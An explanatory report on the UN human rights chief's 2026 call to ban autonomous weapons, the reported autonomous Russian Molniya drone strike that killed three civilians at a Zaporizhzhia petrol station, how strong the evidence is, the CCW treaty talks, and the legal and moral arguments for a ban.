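# Volker Türk's September 2026 call to ban autonomous weapons and the reported drone killings in Ukraine

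## What Volker Türk said, and the terms of the debate

On 7 September 2026, Volker Türk, the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights, spoke for half an hour in Geneva at the opening of the 63rd session of the Human Rights Council, the UN's 47-member human rights body. Two of his sentences concerned autonomous weapons, which, once activated by a person, select a target and apply force to it without further human intervention. Critics call them "killer robots". Türk cited reports that Russian weapons of this kind had killed three people in Ukraine, and he called on states to ban them. Three days before the speech, a UN expert group had adopted a non-binding text on such weapons. A conference of states was due to decide ten weeks after the speech whether to negotiate a treaty.

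In the transcript, UN Geneva's *HRC 63* (2026), Türk's short passage on autonomous weapons falls between a remark on civilian casualties in Ukraine and an appeal for peace talks. He said he was "horrified by reports that fully autonomous drones launched by the Russian Federation" had killed three Ukrainians "last month". He added that Ukraine had "reportedly also field tested such weapons", and joined calls for "the urgent prohibition of weapons that can take lives without human involvement". He did not name the place, the type of drone or the source of the reports. Much of the press attention went instead to his warning, later in the speech, that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity.

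Türk asked for a prohibition on autonomous weapons. AFP's Japanese-language report *ウクライナに「殺人ロボット」投入報告、国連人権トップが規制求める* (2026) mentions a ban in its text but uses the word for "regulation" in its headline. A prohibition forbids states to have or use a weapon at all, whereas regulation lets them keep it under conditions, such as limits on where it may operate, for how long and against what.

Türk also spoke of both armies. Reuters' *AI could pose 'existential' risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* (2026) mentioned the accusation against Russia but not the Ukrainian tests. AFP included the tests, as did Global Issues' *AI* (2026), a reprint from the UN's own news service.

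AFP connected the speech with a New York Times report, published on 24 August, about a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine, on 6 July. Türk's phrase "last month" therefore fits the date of the article but not of the deaths, most likely because he or his speechwriter confused the two. Reuters stated outright that the reports placed the killings in August, but there was probably no separate strike that month.

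The most important word is "reports". Reuters had not verified them, and Russia's mission in Geneva did not respond to its questions. Türk offered no findings of his own. He announced no investigation into the drones, though he said in the same speech that a team from his office was investigating violations by Israel and Hezbollah in Lebanon. The UN's press service was also cautious. It left both drone sentences out of its edited version of the speech, UN Geneva's *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk’s Global Update*, and its notice about an appeal made in August referred to "unconfirmed reports" of autonomous drones on the battlefield. The speech is therefore good evidence of what Türk wanted, but it adds nothing to the newspaper's account of what happened in Zaporizhzhia.

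### What a High Commissioner can do

The UN General Assembly created Türk's post in 1993, and its holder works through information and persuasion. In September, Türk described the job as monitoring and documenting violations and helping states with advice and training. In June, according to the transcript in UN Geneva's *HRC 62* (2026), he reported that his staff had verified more than 7,000 civilians killed or injured in Ukraine in the first five months of the year. They had also documented more than 1,000 civilian deaths from drone strikes in Sudan between January and May. Courts, including the International Court of Justice, have cited the office's work. The office could in principle examine the strike of 6 July too, but establishing from wreckage what a drone's software did in the last minute of flight is harder than establishing that the drone killed three people.

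None of this lets the High Commissioner make weapons law. States do that by treaty, and a treaty binds only the states that accept it. He has no vote in the negotiations and cannot order an army to give up a weapon or punish one that keeps it. Even his investigators often depend on the goodwill of governments. The team in Lebanon went there with the government's agreement, and in September Türk was still asking for access to places of detention in Venezuela. His office's budget is also modest. He told the Council in June that the office needed less for the whole year than the world spends on weapons and soldiers in two hours.

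Türk had poor standing with Russia and the United States, the two most prominent opponents of new binding rules on autonomous weapons. Reuters noted that he had won a second four-year term in July despite opposition from both, and that he was about to become the first High Commissioner to begin one. With the vote over, he had little reason to soften his words, but he had no special influence over the two governments whose consent a treaty would most need.

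### The demand in June, September and November

The September sentence was the second of three statements that Türk made on the subject in 2026, and the wording changed each time.

On 15 June Türk told the Council that the UN had warned for years against lethal autonomous weapons and that "this reality is now upon us". In the text given in UN Geneva's *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk Global Update*, he wanted states to consider the moral and legal questions, find a common approach that protects civilians, and update their legal frameworks "to require human control and ensure accountability". He did not ask for a ban. An AFP report that day, Space War's *Robot weapons must not become 'licence for atrocity crimes': UN*, fairly said he had called on countries to "urgently regulate" the weapons. *UN calls for drone regulation in conflict zones* (Ford, 2026) misrepresented his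 remarks by referring to "autonomous weapons systems such as drones" and to a treaty on unmanned drones in general. Most military drones have a pilot on the ground. Türk had discussed ordinary drone warfare and autonomous weapons in the same passage, but nothing he said about the dead in Sudan implied that software had selected them as targets.

By 13 November, three days before the treaty conference, Türk had become more specific. Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots’* (2026) reports that he called on states to agree urgently on a treaty with two prohibitions. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people, whether by design or in practice, and weapons whose workings and effects their users cannot fully understand, predict, explain and control. He said human judgement had to stay at the centre of any decision to use force, because machines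 do not grasp the value of a life or assess a situation as people can. Descriptions of his proposal again differed. The UN's press service summarised it as a treaty "regulating" the weapons, while the web address of his office's press release includes "banning killer robots".

Türk's demand hardened between June and September, from a duty of human control to a prohibition. The change was smaller than it sounds, because a law requiring human control over every use of force would in effect ban any weapon that operated without it.

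The change in Türk's position from September to November is harder to interpret. If the September wording is taken literally, he retreated, because a ban on anything that "can take lives without human involvement" is very wide. Warships already carry anti-missile systems that can work fully autonomously, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). The September ban would cover these systems because they could kill the crew of an aircraft, while the November version would allow them if the navy used them against missiles and knew how they would behave.

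He more likely meant the narrower ban all along. In September he said he was joining calls that others had made. The most prominent was a joint appeal published two weeks earlier, on 25 August. It came from António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the law of armed conflict. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) lists the two kinds of weapon they wanted to prohibit, unpredictable ones and ones that target people. Türk named the same two in November. ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* reported that the appeal stopped short of a blanket ban.

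### One attack, step by step

The phrase "without human involvement" is imprecise, because people build, load and launch every weapon. Types of drone differ in which steps of an attack still involve a person.

Suppose an army wants to destroy fuel trucks on a road behind the enemy's lines. A commander picks the stretch of road, and a drone flies there. The next step is to search the road and tell trucks apart from buses and tractors. Choosing one of several trucks as the target is called target selection, and it is distinct from choosing the road. The decision to strike follows, then the last few hundred metres of flight and the explosion.

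With a remote-controlled drone, a pilot does all of this after the commander has picked the road. The pilot watches the picture from the drone's camera, steers by radio and can turn the drone away until the last second. The radio link is the weak point, because an enemy can jam it with noise on the same frequencies, and hills or the curve of the earth can block it, often just as the drone drops towards its target.

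Engineers addressed this problem with last-stage lock-on. The pilot still flies the drone to the road, finds a truck and marks it on the screen. Software then follows the marked patch from one camera image to the next and steers towards it, so the attack goes ahead even if the link fails. Because a human selected the target, a drone of this type falls outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. But if the link has failed and a school bus pulls up beside the truck, nobody can call the drone off. Tracking software also sometimes slips from the marked object to a similar one next to it.

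In an autonomous attack, the crew's part ends earlier, once it has entered an area and perhaps a type of target and launched the drone. According to Human Rights Watch (2025), a campaign group that wants a ban, software then uses data from cameras, radar or heat sensors to identify a target, and the weapon strikes without anyone reviewing or approving the choice. The crew knows what sort of thing the drone is meant to hit, but not which truck it will hit, when, or who will be standing there. The central concern in ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) is that users will probably not know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where.

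An autonomous weapon need not use artificial intelligence or be a drone. A ship's gun that fires at anything fast and incoming on its radar meets the definition, even with quite simple software. A very advanced program that proposes targets for an officer to approve one by one does not, and nor does a drone that flies itself to a place where a pilot takes over. Systems that select a target and fire unless a supervisor stops them in time are an awkward case. They meet the definition because they can kill without any human act, but their makers can truthfully say that a person is watching.

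The Zaporizhzhia strike is also awkward because a person and software reportedly each made part of the targeting decision. According to AFP's summary of the newspaper report, a human operator programmed the drone to go to a particular petrol station, where it picked out by itself what appears to have been a propane tank. The choice of a tank rather than a person also matters, because *World must rein in autonomous weapons* (Larson, 2026) reported on 25 August, a day after the newspaper's story, that experts knew of no confirmed use of an autonomous weapon directly against people.

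### The three rules of humanitarian law

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to attacks with any weapon, including autonomous ones. Three of its rules come up constantly in the debate. They are set out most fully in the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, and in substance they bind all states as customary law.

Under the rule of distinction, an attacker may target only fighters and military objects. Civilians may not be targeted, nor may soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. A petrol station is normally a civilian object, but it may become a lawful target if an army fuels its vehicles there. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must presume that he is.

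Proportionality covers the harm an attacker expects to cause civilians while aiming at something else. The attack is unlawful if that harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. There is no formula for this comparison, so somebody has to make it from the facts at the time. For example, expected harm to two bystanders may be lawful if the target is an ammunition store but unlawful if it is a single truck.

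The duty of precautions falls on those who plan or decide on an attack. They must do what is feasible to check that the target is military, choose means and timing that spare civilians, and cancel or suspend the attack if it turns out that the target is not what they thought or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

In an attack like the one on the road, the pilot of a remote-controlled drone can apply all three rules until just before impact. The crew of an autonomous drone has to apply them before launch, based on what it expects the drone to find, and leave anything unexpected to sensors and software. The UN and the ICRC doubt that these can handle the task. One difficulty JURIST mentions is telling civilians, the wounded and people who are surrendering apart from lawful targets. A heat sensor registers a man with a rifle and a man with a spade in much the same way. But the rules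 place duties on people and states, not on the device, so the legal question about any given attack is what the commander could foresee when he sent the weapon. He can foresee much more in a patch of open sea with only warships in it than in a town.

### The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

Talks on whether these rules need supplementing take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its restrictions are set out in separate protocols, each covering one type of weapon, such as landmines, incendiary weapons or blinding lasers. A state can join some protocols and not others. New law on autonomous weapons would take the form of another protocol, which Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, urged states to start negotiating.

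The parties decide by consensus, so any state, whatever its military power, can block a proposal by objecting. Delegations therefore trim a text in advance until the most reluctant government can accept it, and a state that wants no result can avoid one without arguing against the substance. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* (2025) describes earlier meetings at which some states prevented substantive debate, for example by refusing to confirm the rules of procedure.

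The UN General Assembly can pass a resolution by majority vote. In December 2023, Global Issues notes, 152 states voted for a resolution affirming that autonomous weapons must respect the laws of war, while four voted against and 11 abstained. Such resolutions are not binding. The CCW can produce binding law, but a single opposing state can block it.

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems does the detailed work. The parties set it up in 2016, after two years of informal talks, and every party may attend. The "experts" are government delegations, largely diplomats and military lawyers. The group's latest mandate, which ran out in 2026, was to draw up elements of a possible instrument. By September 2025, 42 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of its draft (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). Others were not, and the group could adopt nothing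 without their agreement. Le Poidevin (2026) explained in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* that in the mandate's final year the group was considering a non-binding text that might prepare the ground for later negotiations.

The group adopted that text on 4 September, the Friday before Türk's speech. It describes the weapons and acknowledges that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, though Human Rights Watch complains in *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) that Russia and the United States, among others, weakened it. The decision on whether to go further was left to the parties' five-yearly Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November. The conference agreed to continue work on an instrument. The ICRC (2026) regretted that it did not agree on a clear mandate to negotiate a legally binding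 one.

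## What is known about the drone strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded beside a petrol station in Ukrainian-held Zaporizhzhia, killing a student and two men. Seven weeks later The New York Times reported that the drone had flown without a pilot and that onboard software was meant to pick its final target. Nearly all the evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and experts. There is strong evidence that nobody was steering the drone, and fairly strong evidence that its builders meant it to select a target by itself. The evidence that it had done so before it crashed is much weaker.

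### The attack on 6 July

Russian forces attacked petrol stations in Zaporizhzhia from the morning and hurt three people in one of the strikes, according to UNN's *росіяни від ранку атакують АЗС у Запоріжжі* (2026). The fatal strike probably came later. prm.ua's *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station* placed it in the afternoon, citing the regional governor, Ivan Fedorov. KP's *РФ знову атакувала АЗС у Запоріжжі* (2026), an early report of one woman dead and ten people hurt, had the word "again" in its headline. The regional rescue service described a morning attack, but it may have combined the day's strikes into one.

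By the evening, the rescue service had counted two dead and nine injured: five women, three men and an eight-year-old boy (Shpodareva, 2026, *До двох зросла кількість загиблих внаслідок удару Росії по АЗС у Запоріжжі*). A third person died later. *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (CNN Brasil, 2026) names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, 19, who died in hospital, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48. The rescue service's evening list of the dead included only a young woman and a 41-year-old man, so Karpiy must have been the last to die.

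Neither the governor nor the rescuers mentioned artificial intelligence in these first reports. The strike was also a small item in that day's news. Russia had launched 68 missiles and 351 drones at Ukraine overnight, and by evening the death toll in Kyiv alone was 15.

The newspaper's 24 August account added that the drone was a Molniya, one of a group of about six, and that Russia was sending such drones at the city in waves. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the drone hit a wall of an apartment building in its path and exploded close to people who had taken shelter below. CNN Brasil adds that the blast threw fragments over the area.

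On the day of the strike, Fedorov gave a slightly different account, saying that the drone hit the grounds of the petrol station and damaged cars there. Both accounts can be true if the building is close to the forecourt and fragments reached the cars. If they conflict, the later one deserves more trust, because the people who gave it had weeks to examine the wreckage, while the governor spoke within hours.

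### How the drone is thought to have worked

The Molniya, Russian for "lightning", is a mass-produced, fixed-wing drone that explodes at the end of a one-way flight. A pilot steers the ordinary version through a camera. Ukrainian officials believe the drones over Zaporizhzhia were a newer version, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) gives the fullest summary of how the officials think it works.

A person first chooses a site, such as a particular petrol station, and programs the drone to fly there. The drone's computer can compare stored images of the terrain with what the camera films below and correct the course when they do not match. The drone therefore needs no pilot to navigate, and jamming the radio frequencies that pilots use does not stop it.

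Near the site, the computer switches from finding a place to finding an object. Engineers have trained its software on pictures of certain kinds of object, and it searches the camera image for anything that looks enough like one of them. Propane tanks are the example in every account. When the software finds a match, the drone steers towards it.

The software chooses only which object on the site to hit. In last-stage lock-on, a pilot makes that choice, and Meduza notes that until now armies had used machine vision at scale only for lock-on. The difference matters for bystanders because software trained to find propane tanks will not detect people next to one unless its builders also trained it to do so, and nothing in the accounts suggests they did.

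### The evidence for autonomy

Investigators found cameras in the wreckage of these drones but no antennas for communicating with an operator, which ordinary radio piloting requires. Both armies also use drones that a pilot controls through a thin optical fibre trailing behind them, but that explanation is unlikely here because such a drone carries a reel of cable and none of the descriptions of the wreckage mentions one. It is harder to rule out that the drones flew to a fixed point on the map and exploded there, as long-range attack drones have done for years, without a pilot or software selecting anything on arrival. The missing antennas are therefore good evidence that there was no pilot, but they do not show how the drones were supposed to find their targets.

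Ukrainian air defence officials said that none of the half-dozen drones gave off radio signals in flight, which supports the same conclusion. A pilot can steer a drone only if it transmits its camera picture, so almost certainly nobody was watching through the cameras of these drones. Unlike the wreckage, this evidence concerns the fatal drone itself in flight on the day of the strike, but outsiders have only the officials' word for what their receivers picked up. Like the missing antenna, the lack of signals is also compatible with a flight to a fixed point.

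Meduza lists the drones' arrival in waves among the reasons to think they were autonomous. This is weak evidence, because armies also send piloted and pre-programmed drones in waves. At most, it suggests that Russia may not have needed a pilot for each drone.

Much of the coverage focused on the computer that investigators found inside the drones. It was a Jetson Orin, a module that the American chip company Nvidia makes for robots and computer vision and that costs a few hundred dollars. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), The New York Times showed its photographs to Nvidia, which confirmed the identification. No other part of the physical evidence has such confirmation from outside Ukraine. However, Nvidia could not confirm which drone the module came from or what it had been doing.

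The module is powerful enough to recognise objects in a video, so the drone could have selected its own target. It could equally have used the module only to follow the terrain or to track a target that a pilot had marked. The Insider notes that on 12 August Ukraine's military intelligence reported the same module in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom, which may need it only to navigate. The headlines about an "Nvidia-guided" drone therefore rely on the module, which is the weakest evidence of who chose the target.

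The data stored on the module is more informative. It was not encrypted, so the investigators could open it, and they found images of the terrain that support the account of how the drone navigated. Somebody had to prepare and load these images before the flight, so they are evidence of human planning as much as of autonomy. They don't show what the drone did once it arrived.

The investigators also read the drone's code, which they said showed the kinds of object it had been trained to recognise and attack. This is the best evidence that the drone was built to select targets, because a drone that flies to a fixed point or merely follows landmarks does not need a list of target types. A piloted drone might use such a list to suggest targets, but these drones had no radio link through which a pilot could accept or refuse a suggestion. The case therefore depends on both the list and the missing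 antenna. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands Zaporizhzhia's air defence, told the newspaper that "machines are making decisions to strike", which is a fair description of what the drone was designed to do.

It is less certain as a description of what happened on 6 July, because a list of target types does not show whether the selection software was switched on for that flight, what it detected in the camera image, or whether it had selected a target when the drone hit the wall. No published account mentions a record of the final seconds.

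It is unclear whether the module came from the drone that killed the three people. Meduza attributes it to "the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia", while Tom's Hardware refers to modules from this attack and from intact test drones. The Insider mentions computers in the wreckage of "other Russian drones". About six aircraft took part, so a module from "this attack" could have come from any of them. If the readable module came from another drone in the group, the conclusion about the fatal drone assumes that the two were alike. That is a reasonable inference when drones of one type fly together on one day, but it would not meet a court's standard of proof.

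### Ukrainian sources and outside responses

Ukrainians handled all of this evidence before any journalist saw it. Officials showed the newspaper's reporters the wreckage of two drones that had failed to explode, and the reporters photographed the Nvidia module in each. Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three does not appear in the article. This may be because a drone that detonates leaves far less to photograph. The reporters confirmed that Russia had drones of this kind, but not that one of them caused these deaths.

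Ukraine has an interest in the story because it wants other governments to condemn Russian attacks and keep Western electronics out of Russian weapons. Anyone who holds an unencrypted module can alter its contents, so an outside laboratory would want to know who had handled it and when. There is no sign that Ukraine falsified anything, but no independent examination of the module or the fatal drone appears to have become public by early December.

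Warnings about radio-silent Molniya drones came before the three deaths at the petrol station, which counts in Ukraine's favour because it shows that Ukraine did not invent the drones afterwards as an explanation. Serhiy Beskrestnov, a radio specialist known as "Flash" who advises the defence minister, described Molniyas that attacked without a control antenna around 1 July and called them a bad sign, according to ZN.ua's *Дрони "Молнія" почали атакувати об’єкти без антени управління*. On 3 July he published a picture of what he called the autonomous version with AI. DSnews's *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі* (2026) quotes his advice to be careful because drone detectors no longer help. These detectors work by picking up radio signals, so they miss a drone that emits none.

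Beskrestnov and The New York Times differ on how widely Russia uses the drones. He said that Russia had begun to use them on a mass scale in Zaporizhzhia, whereas the newspaper called the system experimental, and Ukrainian officials told it that Russia had been testing there since May. The accounts could both be true if the tests were large. But Beskrestnov may also have counted every Molniya without an antenna as autonomous, including some that only flew to a fixed point. A photograph of the outside of a drone cannot show which kind it is.

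As far as is known, Russia has neither confirmed nor denied the story. Meduza and The Insider carry no response from Moscow, and Russia's mission in Geneva did not answer Reuters' questions after Türk's speech. Nvidia told the newspaper that it does not sell the modules in Russia, but acknowledged that resellers offer them widely and that it cannot track each one after sale. Its response does not address what the computer did.

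Kateryna Bondar, a senior fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, gave the best-known outside assessment. She accepted that the drone had used fully autonomous targeting. Her judgement carries some weight because she has no part in the Ukrainian investigation, but there is no indication in the accounts that she examined the wreckage herself, so she probably relied on the same findings as everyone else.

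Outsiders will often struggle to verify what such drones did. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) argues that a drone with little or no data link may leave no operator's log or video feed, which makes a violation harder to verify and easier to deny. The investigators in Zaporizhzhia were lucky that Russia had left the module unencrypted. If the next version is encrypted, they may be able to establish only that the drone carried a computer.

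Some retellings drop the caution of the original account and make the strike look like a much clearer example of machine choice than it is. The OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, states that the drone "independently selected and struck a gas station" and calls this one of the first confirmed cases of its kind. But a person selected the petrol station, the drone hit a wall instead of its target, and nobody outside Ukraine has confirmed how it was guided.

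### A crash short of the target

Bubynets, Svirin and Karpiy died because the drone hit a building. A wall was not a plausible target for its software, and no account suggests that the software identified any of the three as a target. The immediate cause of their deaths was therefore the drone's failure to avoid an obstacle, which happens with piloted drones too.

Whether the software had chosen a target before the failure depends on the order of events in the last seconds. If the drone had already recognised a tank and turned towards it, that choice set the flight path that led into the apartment building. With another tank or another angle of approach, the drone might have missed the building. If it was still following its terrain images when it crashed, the selection software had not yet acted, and the three people died in a navigation accident of a kind that any pre-programmed missile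 could have.

Most accounts give the first version. Tom's Hardware reports that the drone crashed after choosing its final target, and Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* describes it as "initially targeting propane tanks". Meduza more carefully describes how such drones are believed to work in general, with the petrol station and the tanks as examples. This suggests that investigators inferred the tank from the list of target types and from what normally stands at a petrol station. That is a sensible inference about what the drone would have looked for, but it doesn't establish that the drone had found a tank.

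Even if the crash was only a navigation accident, it would still be related to the lack of a pilot. A pilot with a clear picture would have seen the apartment building and might have climbed over it. He might also have seen people and turned away, though a pilot ordered to hit a petrol station in a city would not necessarily do that. The Zaporizhzhia evidence cannot show how often pilots turn away in practice.

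The attack would have endangered civilians even if everything had worked. It happened on a Monday, at a petrol station in a large city. Propane is explosive, and a direct hit on a tank could have killed more people than the crash did. The largest risk to civilians came from a person's order to attack that site with explosives. Somebody also decided to train the software on propane tanks, presumably expecting to send drones to places that have them.

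The strike is therefore a better example of a weapon whose users could not predict its behavior than of one that seeks out people. Türk's November proposal would prohibit both kinds. Even the Ukrainian investigators do not claim the strike shows that software has begun to select people to kill.

### Later strikes and findings

Petrol stations were regular targets before and after the fatal crash on 6 July. Ukrinform's *Russian drone strikes gas station in Kherson region* (2026) reported that a strike on 5 June killed a woman and injured five people, and that prosecutors opened a war crime investigation. On 9 July, a drone set fire to a station in Zaporizhzhia, killing one person and injuring three, according to UNN's *Армія рф атакувала АЗС у Запоріжжі* (2026). On 3 August, drones injured three people at another station in the city. Later that day, a strike on a station in the Kryvyi Rih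 district, in the neighbouring Dnipropetrovsk region, killed an emergency worker, his young son and a third person. ZMINA's *Russian strike on petrol station in Ukraine’s Dnipropetrovsk Oblast kills three* (2026) reported both strikes.

Nothing known so far connects these other strikes with autonomous drones, but they show that Russian forces were hitting fuel sites in several regions. The decision to send drones to a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July therefore needs no special explanation. A drone that recognises propane tanks would suit such a campaign, but an attack on a petrol station, even a precise one, is not by itself evidence that software chose the target.

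ZMINA cites the UN's human rights monitors in Ukraine, who counted at least 293 civilians killed in Russian strikes in June. The evidence of autonomy concerns three deaths in July. These are a tiny share of the war's civilian deaths, so the case matters mainly for what it may show about where the technology is heading.

In October, LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), Maksym Savanevskyi's explanation of how AI guidance works, described a growing use of AI drones in the war and discussed why jamming may become less effective against them. On 12 November, Militarnyi's *Huliaipole, Ukraine* (2026) reported that Ukrainian paratroopers had struck a launch and control site for Molniya drones near Huliaipole, in the Zaporizhzhia region. A control site implies human operators, so at least some Molniyas probably still had pilots four months after the attack. The use of a Molniya therefore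 does not by itself show that an attack was autonomous.

### Whether it was the first such killing

Journalists reported the strike as a first, but they differed on what was new about it. CNN Brasil described it as the first time that equipment operated by artificial intelligence had killed anyone. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, wrote that experts believed these to be the first deaths inflicted by Russia "without a human in the loop". Bondar made a still narrower claim, that this was the first documented case in which a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting had killed civilians.

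The best-known earlier case comes from Libya. In March 2021 the UN's Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitors the arms embargo for the Security Council, described the fighting around Tripoli a year before. It wrote that drones and autonomous weapons had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. It named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone with rotors, as one of these weapons. The panel said the weapons were programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator, and called this a "fire, forget and find" capability.

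Many news reports took this to mean that an autonomous drone had killed people in 2020, but the panel did not say so. It identified no victim of a Kargu-2 operating by itself, and it published no software or flight record that would show whether a pilot had been in control. Its phrase "remotely engaged" fits a piloted attack at least as well. The panel described what the weapon could do and placed it on the battlefield, but did not state that it had attacked anyone autonomously there. The manufacturer, STM, later denied that the drone could select and attack a target without an operator's command, though it had an obvious reason to deny this.

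The evidence from Zaporizhzhia is stronger than the Libyan report's on almost every point. It includes the names of three people killed, the date and place of the strike, recovered computers, and code that investigators say they have read. The Libyan report's one advantage is that it came from a UN body rather than a party to the war. It shows that a weapon advertised as capable of autonomous attack had reached a battlefield by 2020, but not that such a weapon had killed anyone without a pilot. It therefore leaves some doubt about the claim that the Zaporizhzhia strike was the first such killing, but doesn't refute it.

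A reported Ukrainian test is the more serious challenge. In June 2026 New Scientist published Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy's account of an attack near the town of Chasiv Yar in roughly mid-2024. By his account, ten quadcopters flew towards the front, cut their communications and used onboard software to look for targets. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that two Russian soldiers were killed and that the manufacturer "confirmed" this. "Confirmed" is too strong a word for a claim by a drone maker who may profit from the publicity. Ukraine's government has not confirmed the test.

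If Kokhanovskyy's account is true, autonomous drones killed people two years before the attack in Zaporizhzhia, by striking them directly rather than crashing nearby. The broadest claim that the attack was a first would then be false. Small Wars Journal's August article suggested that the test, if confirmed, would be the first publicly reported use of such weapons against human targets. That is also doubtful, because the UN panel had reported such a use five years earlier, though on thin evidence.

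Neither the Libya case nor the Chasiv Yar case contradicts Bondar's version. The retreating men in Libya and the soldiers near Chasiv Yar were combatants, and neither case involved a Russian weapon. Her claim also includes the word "documented", and the Zaporizhzhia strike is better documented than the other two cases, although Ukraine still holds most of the documents.

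## The case for a ban on weapons that kill without human involvement

In their first joint appeal, the ICRC's 2023 *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General and the President*, António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric asked governments to conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. Three years later, governments had not begun to negotiate one. The second appeal, which the ICRC published on 25 August 2026, sets no deadline. Guterres and Spoljaric wrote only that negotiations "must begin now" and that the Review Conference in November offered the "clearest path available".

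They called "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines" a "moral red line" and warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing" it. According to the Associated Press story in Fortune, *UN warns world is ‘dangerously close’ to letting machines autonomously target* (2026), neither organisation had confirmed the use of such weapons in battle. Yet the ICRC's lawyers, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), call the deployment of autonomous weapons a fact of today's conflicts. They include landmines and ships' anti-missile guns, which armed forces have had for decades, while the news agency most likely meant newer weapons, such as drones that search for targets with AI.

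Türk's September wording is closer to the 2023 call than to the 2026 appeal. In 2023 Guterres and Spoljaric wanted international law to prohibit machines with "the power and discretion to take lives without human involvement". Türk used almost the same words but left out "discretion", which makes his version broader. A ship's anti-missile gun, for example, can kill a pilot but has hardly any discretion.

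Human Rights Watch and the Stop Killer Robots coalition want much the same as Guterres and the ICRC. Human Rights Watch co-founded the coalition, so their agreement with each other is unsurprising. In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument. Both groups demand "meaningful human control", which roughly means the operator understands the weapon, can intervene, and uses it within a limited area and time.

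### Dignity

The moral argument concerns how a person comes to be killed, whoever that person is. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, gives it at length. In outline:

1. A killing can respect human dignity only if whoever decides on it can grasp what a life is worth.
2. A machine cannot grasp this, because it does not live, suffer or die.
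3. An autonomous weapon leaves it to a machine to settle which person dies.
4. Killing people with such weapons therefore violates their dignity, even if they are lawful targets.

Human Rights Watch holds that the conclusion would stand even if the weapons never made a mistake, so better sensors or software would not change it. The argument predates the current drones. Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, told the Human Rights Council that a human being somewhere has to decide to use lethal force and bear the moral cost of each death.

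Supporters of a ban connect their moral objection to law through the Martens clause, an old provision of humanitarian law that protects people under the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers their case. L'Osservatorio's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* describes a meeting on whether those principles could ever let a machine hold powers of life and death. The clause is too vague to settle that question alone, but it gives governments a legal reason to take the moral objection seriously.

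An obvious objection is that no other weapon understands the value of life either. An artillery crew shelling a wood 20 kilometres away never sees the soldiers in it and doesn't weigh their lives one by one, yet few people think this wrongs them in some special way. It is also doubtful that the machine decides in the sense the argument needs. The ICRC's lawyers themselves write that a human always makes the decision to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. If so, the commander who launches an autonomous drone might satisfy Heyns's condition.

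Defenders of the argument can answer that the gunners decide about that wood, at that moment, and can stop if they learn that the men in it are surrendering. The commander of an autonomous weapon approves a category of target, perhaps hours earlier. Human Rights Watch adds that the programmers have already reduced the future victims to data, so nobody considers them as people when the weapon is built or when it strikes. The difference is real, but it is one of degree. The argument is most persuasive against a weapon that roams for hours looking for people, and much less persuasive against one that a soldier releases over a trench a minute before it strikes.

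Human Rights Watch also argues that compassion restrains soldiers but would not restrain a machine. It concedes that a machine would not kill out of fear or anger, and that people violate human rights too, "sometimes egregiously". Part of its evidence that people are naturally reluctant to kill comes from a retired US Army Ranger's research on soldiers. Even if he is right, armies have often overcome that reluctance, and determining whether human control spares civilians in practice requires evidence about actual attacks.

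### Judgement in the particular case

The ICRC's legal argument does not depend on dignity, which its lawyers leave aside in their paper. It starts from distinction, proportionality and precautions:

1. These three rules require a person to judge an attack by its particular circumstances.
2. The user of an autonomous weapon does not know what will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where.
3. The user must therefore judge every possible strike in advance, over the whole area and time in which the weapon is active.
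4. This is feasible only under tight limits, and hardly ever when the targets are people.
5. States should therefore ban autonomous attacks on people and limit the rest.

The ICRC says an attack begins when a person activates the weapon. If it began only when the sensors found a target, no human would be at hand to apply the rules on attacks at that point. On the ICRC's view, a commander who activates a drone for six hours is responsible for anything it might foreseeably strike, even in the sixth hour.

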